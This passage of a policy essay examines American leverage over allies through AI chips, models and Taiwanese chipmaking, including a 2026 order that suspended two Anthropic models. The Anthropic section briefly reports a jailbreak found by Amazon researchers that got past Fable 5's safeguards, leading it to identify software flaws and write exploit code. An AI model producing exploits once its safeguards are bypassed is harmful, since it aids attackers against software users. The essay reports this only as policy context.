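
The other 24 members of Pax Silica had stayed out of the Chinese group, but this is weak evidence that American leverage works. Many of them are old American allies that probably never wanted to join. As with nuclear sanctions, a threat that deters a country leaves little evidence.

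### Chinese chips and Chinese models

A buyer that loses access to American chips has few alternatives. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI processors in their home market, but estimates that Chinese data center chips are still five to ten years behind American ones. The more immediate problem is that China, according to Feldgoise and colleagues, cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering Gulf and Southeast Asian buyers chips in the low thousands, while the UAE was expecting hundreds of thousands from Nvidia.

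Washington has also tried to make Huawei's chips risky to use. On the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology.

Chinese models are much easier to obtain, because developers such as DeepSeek publish them for download. President Xi Jinping has promoted these "open-weight" models to countries that cannot afford or easily get the best American systems. Beijing could restrict this supply too. In October it proposed export controls on some AI technologies, though the draft exempted open-source releases that were already public.

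Chinese models abroad often run on American chips. Feldgoise and colleagues counted at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offered DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia also helps customers install Chinese models on its hardware. A Gulf company can therefore replace an American model with a Chinese one without reducing its dependence on Nvidia.

Washington can still threaten to withhold chips, but threatening to withhold models is less effective when a customer can download a good substitute. It could try to sell chips only to buyers who agree not to run Chinese models, but compliance would be hard to check, and partners could point out that American companies sell the same models. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in other countries. The rule can slow the development of new Chinese models, but foreign customers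 can keep running those already published.

### Offering supply and refusing it

American officials have mostly presented chips and cloud services as an offer. At a summit in India in February 2026, the US delegation promised allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Helberg has called the program to export these technologies the country's "signature AI diplomacy initiative" (New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*).

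An offer causes less resentment than a threat, but it becomes a threat once a partner has built its plans around it. Suppose a country receives 100,000 chips a year and each works for five years. If Washington refuses further licenses after the fifth year, when the country has 500,000 chips, it still has 400,000 a year later and 300,000 the year after that, although they fall behind newer chips. Had Washington refused at the start, the country would have had none. Undelivered chips therefore give Washington more leverage than delivered ones, and releasing them in batches, as it has done in the Gulf, preserves that leverage for longer. With cloud services, leverage grows as the customer moves more of its work there.

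Partners also have to believe that the United States would give up the sale. The Trump administration argued for exporting more chips partly because buyers would otherwise turn to Huawei. If that is true, partners know that refusing to sell to them would send their business to China. But the evidence suggests that Huawei has too few chips to sell, so Washington could probably refuse more safely than its own argument implies.

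Commercial interests also weaken the threat. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip even to China, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Nvidia had wanted that market for years, and FPRI's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how its chief executive, Jensen Huang, cultivated governments in Washington, Taipei and Beijing to keep selling in China, until he resigned amid a scandal on 12 November 2026. A partner that saw these sales go ahead would have reason to doubt that Washington would refuse chips to a friendlier customer for joining a Chinese organization.

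But a seller with more orders than chips loses little by refusing one buyer, because it can sell the same chips to another. Westinghouse, by contrast, had no other customer waiting in 1975 for the reactor that South Korea wanted. A threat to refuse chips is more believable against Kazakhstan than against the UAE, because American companies are to use most of the chips in the UAE and the Emiratis have promised to pay for data centers in the United States.

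## Private companies as suppliers: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Washington can stop access to an AI model in an evening, whereas chips reach a partner in batches over several years. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the American company Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an export license before any foreigner, anywhere, could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

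The letter contained no demands of foreign governments, unlike the American warnings to Seoul and Taipei. But it showed allies how quickly they could lose a service they used. It also showed that the US government needed a private company to cut them off, and that company thought the order was a mistake.

### What the letter ordered

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so the company offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that find and fix flaws in important software.

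Lutnick required a license for any release "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners on Anthropic's staff, because American export law counts sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users. An online service can usually tell which country a customer connects or pays from, but not whether someone in Chicago holds a French passport. An order against users in a single country would therefore be easier to carry out than this one. Anthropic already makes distinctions of that kind. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies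 majority-owned by Chinese firms, though no American law required it to.

### Why a model stops and a chip does not

Fable 5's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored on servers that Anthropic owns or rents. Each request goes over the internet to those servers, which check the user's account, run the calculation and send back an answer. Anthropic can cut off a user simply by having its servers reject that user's requests.

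An Nvidia chip in a customer's own building keeps working even if Nvidia stops providing repairs and updates, because the customer already has the electricity, cooling and software it needs. A customer who rents the same chip from an American cloud company can lose access to it at once, because the company can close the account.

Just Security, an American law and policy journal, points out that anyone who has a model's weights can run it without restrictions and modify it. This is why the Biden administration tried to control the export of weights through its Diffusion Rule. Anthropic does not release its weights, which protects the models from misuse and also makes a sudden cutoff possible.

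### The stated reason

Lutnick wrote in a letter that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The two accounts can both be true, because the letter could have named the danger without giving evidence for it.

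The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and weaker models of its own. It found that several could identify the same flaws and that all could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if the finding is right, the order denied foreign spies very little, because they could have used a model it did not restrict.

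The government has said less about its reasoning. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He said another part of the department did such evaluations. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

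The events of that Friday are in dispute. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" and said the administration had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a rival claim that the government acted because Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others suspected a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for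 autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. None of these accounts describes Washington as trying to change what an allied government did.

### A doubtful legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a license for something other companies may do freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China, but has never issued one this broad.

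*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. That regulation is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, and the department had never before used it to require a license for every foreigner worldwide.

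The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software in the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government controls an emerging technology.

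These doubts were little help to foreign customers. A court might eventually have ruled against the order, but the models became unavailable the same evening, and the dispute ended before any ruling.

### The terms on which access returned

The US restored access in stages, starting with American organizations. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5, without a license, to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, all in the United States, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

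On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give government evaluators earlier access to new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government tests. Foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to give them access.

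The episode is therefore a case of leverage over a company, because Washington withheld permission to sell and Anthropic made concessions to get it back. Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Miami Herald), although no American law requires government approval before a company releases a model. On 2 June, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government. Kessler told Congress that other developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that process.

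Allies have no similar list of terms to meet. In early August the administration reportedly completed a framework for the most advanced models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

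### How allies took it

The order treated Canada and Japan the same as China. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had just been invited to join Project Glasswing and learned on the day of the order that it would get no access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to an earlier preview version of Mythos.

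Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, doubted that anyone could name "a more trusted partner than Europe". *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the mood in Brussels as especially sour because the EU was then preparing to join Pax Silica, the American group on AI supply chains. President Emmanuel Macron of France called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist" (The News International, *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026).

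The loss from this cutoff (D in the earlier illustration) was small for most users, such as those who wanted help with ordinary programming, because Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors kept working. It was larger for organizations like ENISA that wanted to use Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did.

The effect on trust may last longer. Allies lost access even though they had refused no American request. This raises q, the chance of being cut off despite complying, and so weakens later threats. Allied governments might still see the June order as a clumsy response to a security scare rather than a policy toward them, since Americans lost access too. That explanation fits the next two weeks less well, because the first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American.

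Within days, allies asked for better terms. At the G7 summit in France, leaders discussed with Lutnick a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes Macron leading those talks. The scheme would give allies the assurance they lacked in June, but Washington could remove them from it, much as it can withdraw exemptions from its rules on chipmaking machines.

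### State uranium and private models

In the nuclear cases, the US government owned much of what it threatened to withhold. It built the American enrichment plants during and after the Second World War, sold enriched uranium from them to foreign power stations, and privatized the business only in 1998. The Export-Import Bank, which was to finance South Korea's reactor, was also a government agency. Officials could therefore stop a loan or a fuel delivery themselves.

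Private companies mattered too. Westinghouse and General Electric built the reactors and wanted to sell them, and foreign companies such as Saint-Gobain and Uhde supplied technology that Washington preferred to keep off the market. The American position in uranium also weakened. In 1974 the US government stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked, which made foreign customers doubt they could rely on it. European governments were already building their own enrichment capacity through the British, Dutch and German company Urenco and the French-led Eurodif, and the Soviet Union was selling enrichment to Western Europe. The customers responded much as Carney did, although the cause in 1974 was a shortage rather than a security order.

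Private companies own almost all AI models and chips, so Washington cannot withhold them from its own stock. It has to license, forbid or order what the owners do. Liu and Turobov distinguish between where a company has its headquarters and where it produces, and this helps show which government can control a supplier and how.

Anthropic is based in the United States, so an American order reached it directly. Nvidia is also based there, so Washington can tell it whom to sell to, even though TSMC makes most of its processors in Taiwan, in factories Washington doesn't control. A Microsoft data center in Ireland is under Irish and European law, and the Irish government could close it or cut its power. But an American order to close an account would go to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. How much leverage Washington gets from a company's American headquarters depends on the law and on how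 hard the company resists.

### Nvidia against the controls

Nvidia has resisted more successfully than any other supplier. It attacked the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 as misguided, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips it could no longer sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly called the export controls a failure, arguing that they reduced American companies' sales and encouraged Chinese rivals.

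Huang met Trump in July 2025, and the administration then agreed to allow H20 sales again. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales to China. The share rose to 25 percent with the H200 decision that December. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration turned this share into an import tariff, payable when the Taiwanese-made chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

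Lobbying was only one reason for the reversal. American officials also linked the H20 decision to trade talks in which they wanted China to resume exporting rare-earth magnets that American factories needed. This reverse dependence, of the United States on China, might have produced the same decision without Huang. The two explanations support each other, since a president looking for a concession to offer Beijing could choose one that an American company was already requesting.

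The revenue share still weakens American policy in a way that no nuclear-era arrangement did. It gives the government a financial reason to let the sales continue. When Washington presses a partner to give up Chinese business, the partner can also answer that the United States is making money from such business itself.

Nvidia's position weakened in November 2026, when it announced Huang's resignation, effective immediately. Days later the Commerce Department issued the rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. It requires data centers and chip exporters to check who owns or controls their customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that the rule also requires new licenses for advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a higher risk that buyers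 will pass chips on. By then, American officials were examining $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although the bureau itself administers export controls. *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Nvidia set up a committee to oversee export controls and that its existing trade compliance staff will report to the committee. The new rule relies heavily on companies like Nvidia to know their customers, so the government still needs cooperation from Nvidia, the supplier that fought its controls hardest.

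### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

Microsoft's case shows a company carrying out American policy, though exactly what it did is disputed. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies need a license to provide services to anyone under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

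Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending services to the court, and said only that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process leading to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. That wording leaves open whether Microsoft closed Khan's account or the court removed him to keep service for everyone else. Either way, Khan lost his email in the Netherlands because of an American sanction on him, though no order addressed Microsoft by name. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge also under sanctions, later told *Le Monde* that American companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts.

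The incident was awkward for Microsoft, which had just tried to reassure its European customers. In April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. Complying allies wanted similar assurances in the nuclear cases, but this one comes from the supplier instead of the government. The promise to go to court has limited value because Microsoft would probably have to obey the order while the case went on. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June 2026 order but still switched off its models within hours. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent.

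In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company. The change would make the court less dependent on Microsoft.

### Partners look for substitutes

The June order strengthened a European campaign for technological independence that had begun well before. That month, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, published *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note urging European states to make control of their digital dependencies a priority.

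France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it was replacing the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart made a similar change, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The agencies could hardly have chosen new suppliers in the days after 12 June, so older worries about Palantir are probably a better explanation. The European Commission has proposed more money for European technology, and in July it published a plan to secure reliable access to advanced AI for cyber defense. Europe's best-known AI developer, Mistral of Paris, has formed a military AI alliance with the German defense company Helsing, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

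Governments often call such efforts "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run under its own control. These projects vary widely in their independence, and Stanford University researchers have found that many still rely on American vendors. Mistral itself announced in 2025 that it would build a data center near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Deutsche Telekom chose Nvidia for an industrial AI center in Munich. A project called OpenAI for Germany offers an American model to German public agencies through an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's cloud technology.

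How exposed such a project is depends on which part is American.

| What a European customer uses | What Washington could order | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| An American model that its developer runs | The developer closes the account | The same day |
| A downloaded model in an American company's cloud | The cloud company closes the account | The same day, unless the customer has another provider ready |
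| A downloaded model on Nvidia chips in a European data center | Nvidia stops sales, repairs and updates | Over months and years |

A customer that moves from the top row to the bottom one still depends on the United States, but it gains time to negotiate or find another supplier. It must also do without the best American models, which are not available for download. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to divide its systems, with home-grown ones for national security data and American ones for most businesses. That would protect the uses where a government can least tolerate a sudden cutoff.

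Chinese models are another substitute. The German Marshall Fund reports that the best of them can do most of what Fable 5 does. A European security agency might hesitate to use one, but a software company in Jakarta or São Paulo has less reason to hesitate.

Chips remain the hardest part to replace. Each European data center that runs on Nvidia's processors protects its users from a repeat of 12 June, but it also increases the number of chips Europe will have to buy from the same American company when the current ones wear out.

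## Taiwan's chip factories: when the protector needs the protected

Nvidia can sell Europe replacement chips only if TSMC makes them, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, which China claims. When Washington forced Taiwan to stop its plutonium work in 1977, the United States depended on Taiwan for little. Today American AI companies could hardly expand without Taiwanese factories. This reverse dependence resembles Washington's need for a route through Pakistan in the 1980s, and it may allow Taiwan to refuse some American demands.

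### What a halt would cost

TSMC had 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking business in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce research reported by Focus Taiwan. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts it at 73 percent in the first quarter. Both counts include cheap, older chips. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, forecasts 44 percent for the year because he defines the industry more broadly.

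TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher but less certain. The usual figure of about 90 percent comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association, which gave Taiwan 92 percent of the capacity for processors below 10 nanometers in 2019. (These labels name generations of technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) The figure is old, and TSMC now has rivals in making the most advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer products on the market before TSMC did. But they make far fewer chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, no other contract chipmaker has competitive volume at the processes that Nvidia's AI chips use.

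TSMC's share of AI chips outside China is probably also above 90 percent, since it makes the main processors of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that almost all AI companies work with TSMC (郑栩彤, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut American output by 6.7 percent in the first year, China's by 16.7 percent and Taiwan's by 40 percent. A blockade without a war would cut American output by 3.3 percent. These estimates include lost trade and financial panic, so they overstate the cost of a halt at TSMC alone. They also predate most of the AI boom, which has made American companies more dependent on TSMC.

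The loss would last for years. The 2021 report estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmaking would take at least three years and $350 billion. In July, Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a process, preparing the factories and reaching high volume takes more than five years. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the United States is vulnerable as well as sensitive, because it could not adapt quickly.

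### Which side would lose less

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany gained influence over its small trading partners in southeastern Europe. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up less than 2 percent of Germany's imports. Either government could have stopped the trade, but only Bulgaria would have suffered badly, so Germany could ask for favors. Keohane and Nye generalized this in 1977, arguing that power goes to the side that would lose less from a break.

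The earlier illustration of nuclear sanctions left out the protector's own loss. Subtracting that loss from the partner's gives a rough measure of a threat's strength. The numbers below are invented.

| American threat | Taiwan's loss | American loss | Weight of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw protection, 1977 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Withdraw protection, 2026 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Tax Taiwanese goods, 2026 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
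| Withdraw protection, after many factories have moved | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Suppose Taiwan accepts a demand whenever the harm from complying is less than the weight of the threat. In 2026, Washington can then get a concession with a harm of 2.5 by threatening tariffs, but not by threatening to abandon the island, even though abandonment would hurt Taiwan far more. It can't get a concession with a harm of 5 with either threat. In the last row it can, which is one reason for Taiwan to worry about moving factories to the United States.

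The subtraction is crude because it treats a point of American loss as equal to a point of Taiwanese loss. Taiwan could lose its independence, while the United States would face a severe recession.

### The silicon shield

Some Taiwanese leaders see the chip factories as protection. The journalist Craig Addison popularized the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, and President Tsai Ing-wen used it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. The argument is that China would hesitate to attack because its own industry needs Taiwanese chips, and that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

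One objection is that the factories give China a reason to attack. The weaker version is that China would like to own them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader could not operate the factories, because they need constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, software and parts. The stronger version is that China could gain just by denying the chips to the United States. American export controls have made this more plausible, because Chinese companies can no longer buy TSMC's best AI processors and so have less to lose if production stops. The controls may therefore weaken the first part of the shield.

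The second part is also doubtful. The United States backed Taiwan in the crises of 1954–55 and 1958, long before the island had a chip industry, so American protection doesn't depend only on chips. America's need for the chips doesn't guarantee protection either. In 2024 Donald Trump complained that Taiwan had taken "about 100%" of America's chip business and said it should pay for its defense. The *Washington Post* reported in September 2025 that he had declined that summer to approve more than $400 million in military aid to Taiwan while he sought a trade deal with China.

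In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that if Taiwan made 95 percent of the chips, the United States could not count on getting the ones it needed to defend the island. He wanted half of America's supply made at home.

The shield would certainly fade if production moved, but how quickly depends on which chips move and how many.

### Cutting off Chinese customers

TSMC has given up Chinese customers whenever American rules required it. In May 2020 Washington used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, then TSMC's second-largest customer. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and stopped shipping to it that September.

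In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made chip inside one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC cut off the customer that had apparently ordered the chip. That November the Commerce Department told TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and TSMC again complied.

US military protection of Taiwan is not needed to explain why TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC cannot run its factories without American equipment, and it gets most of its revenue from American companies. It also had plenty of other buyers for the capacity Huawei had used. America's need for TSMC's chips did not help the company resist, because Washington could threaten fines or restrict particular tools without closing a factory.

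Taiwan's government has gone further than TSMC was required to. In June 2025 it put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own export control list, so Taiwanese companies need a license to supply them. Taiwan has its own reasons to keep technology from China, which threatens to invade it, so it is hard to say how much American pressure contributed.

Taipei has tried using chips as leverage, though not against Washington. In September 2025, Taipei announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which was trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of its capital. Taipei suspended the restrictions two days later, after South Africa asked for talks. South Africa could do little to Taiwan in return, whereas the United States supplies most of Taiwan's weapons and buys most of TSMC's chips.

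### The trade terms of 2026

Taiwan's clearest refusal came on 1 October 2025, when Cheng Li-chiun, its vice premier and chief trade negotiator, said Taiwan would not agree to Lutnick's fifty-fifty split. American tariffs on most Taiwanese goods were then 20 percent, according to Supply Chain Dive. The memorandum that the two governments signed on 15 January 2026 did not include the split. Under the deal, the general tariff is capped at 15 percent, a U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet says. In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit for them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan trade agreement leaves major questions open*.

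The most important terms concern Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. According to Baker McKenzie, an American law firm, a Taiwanese company building a chip plant in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying these tariffs. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its output. The company can then import 150 chips tariff-free for every 100 it makes in America, so if it used its full allowance, it would make 40 percent of its American supply in the country. The lower limit gives the company a reason to start another plant.

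In January, Lutnick described a larger goal of bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain to the United States, and warned that companies that did not build there would probably face 100 percent tariffs. Cheng said in February that moving 40 percent was impossible. The formal trade agreement that month repeated only a general promise. According to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Taiwan will work with Washington on industrial parks that help the United States "substantially increase its domestic production capacity", and Washington will give Taiwan preferential treatment on chip tariffs. Taiwan's legislature had to review the agreement before it could take effect, according to World Trade Scanner's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

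In February the Supreme Court ruled that the law behind the 20 percent tariff did not authorize tariffs, which removed part of Washington's threat. The ruling did not affect Section 232, so Washington could still threaten tariffs on chips.

In July TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. Wei attributed this to strong demand from American customers and said that the schedule would depend on the market. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents the investment as a result of the January deal. Demand and the deal probably both contributed. TSMC was already short of capacity, but it could have put more of the new plants in Taiwan, where they cost less to run.

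Trump then counted $100 billion of TSMC's investment twice. At a groundbreaking in Arizona on 4 December 2026, Wei announced a $100 billion investment, and Trump said the total was now $365 billion. TSMC said its investment "remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official repeated the higher figure anyway, according to 凤凰网科技's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026). Washington can hardly enforce a promise if the two sides disagree about its size by $100 billion.

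### Arizona's factories and Taiwan's newest processes

TSMC's Arizona plants have so far followed its Taiwanese ones by several years.

| Arizona plant | Process | High-volume production in Taiwan | High-volume production in Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | 2022 | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Since December 2022 | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm | Since late 2025 | Planned before 2030 |
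| Fifth | 1.4 nm, according to Trump | Planned for 2028 | No date announced |

TSMC has sped up the second plant. In April it expected to start production in the second half of 2027, Focus Taiwan reported, and by October it had settled on the third quarter, according to 张雅琦 in *台积电法说会*. It had started building the third plant by January and was applying for permits for more construction, according to a company statement on SemiWiki. In October Wei also said that TSMC was evaluating sites in Texas.

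凤凰网科技 reports that TSMC's full Arizona plan is for 12 chipmaking and packaging plants and a research center. Packaging, which joins a processor to its memory chips, has been a bottleneck. Nvidia unveiled its first American-made wafer of Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Until the Arizona packaging plants open, a halt in Taiwan could keep chips that TSMC has already etched in America from being finished.

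Even then, most production would remain in Taiwan. TSMC wants the Arizona site to process at least 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*, while Zeng reports a company-wide target of 165,000 for the 3-nanometer process alone. TSMC is building 13 more plants in Taiwan. Before the latest expansion, it expected about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometers and below to be in Arizona eventually. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

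TSMC predicts that its overseas plants will lower its gross margin, which was 67.7 percent in the second quarter, by only 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later. The greater harm to Taiwan's government is strategic, because each new American plant reduces what the United States would lose if Taiwan's factories stopped.

Taipei has therefore concentrated on keeping the newest technology. Taiwanese officials have described a rule called N-2, under which TSMC's overseas plants must stay two generations behind its best process at home. According to Chuang's *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home* (2026), the cabinet respects TSMC's expansion in America as a response to demand. But it has promised to work to keep the most advanced technology on the island (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026).

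Trump's remarks in December may put this policy in doubt. He said the fifth Arizona plant would be the first anywhere to make 1.4-nanometer chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC's Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). That is very unlikely, because TSMC plans to begin volume production of these chips in 2028 and had only just broken ground on the plant. Its second Arizona plant, by comparison, will have taken more than four years from announcement to volume production. The fifth plant could still make 1.4-nanometer chips after Taiwan does. Whether that would break the N-2 rule may depend on whether officials count A13 and A12, two extensions of the 1.4-nanometer process that TSMC plans for 2029, as new generations.

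### Does protection still outweigh chips?

Taiwan would find it very hard to deliberately stop supplying the United States, because TSMC would lose most of its customers and Washington could cut off its chipmaking tools. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, describes the company as increasingly open about its bargaining power, but that power is over customers who want more chips than it can make, and Taipei cannot easily use it against Washington. The danger to the US chip supply comes mainly from a Chinese attack or blockade. US dependence on Taiwan's chips therefore gives Washington a strong reason not to abandon Taiwan, but it does little to stop Washington from using tariffs, fines or export rules.

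The record since 2020 fits this explanation. Taiwan and TSMC accepted the controls on Chinese customers and promised huge investments. They refused to split production fifty-fifty or move 40 percent of the industry, and Washington lowered its general tariff anyway. But these refusals are weak evidence that chips now outweigh protection. Nobody could have moved that much production within a few years, so Lutnick may have been asking for more than he expected to get. There is also no public sign that he threatened to withhold arms sales to Taiwan or American help in a war.

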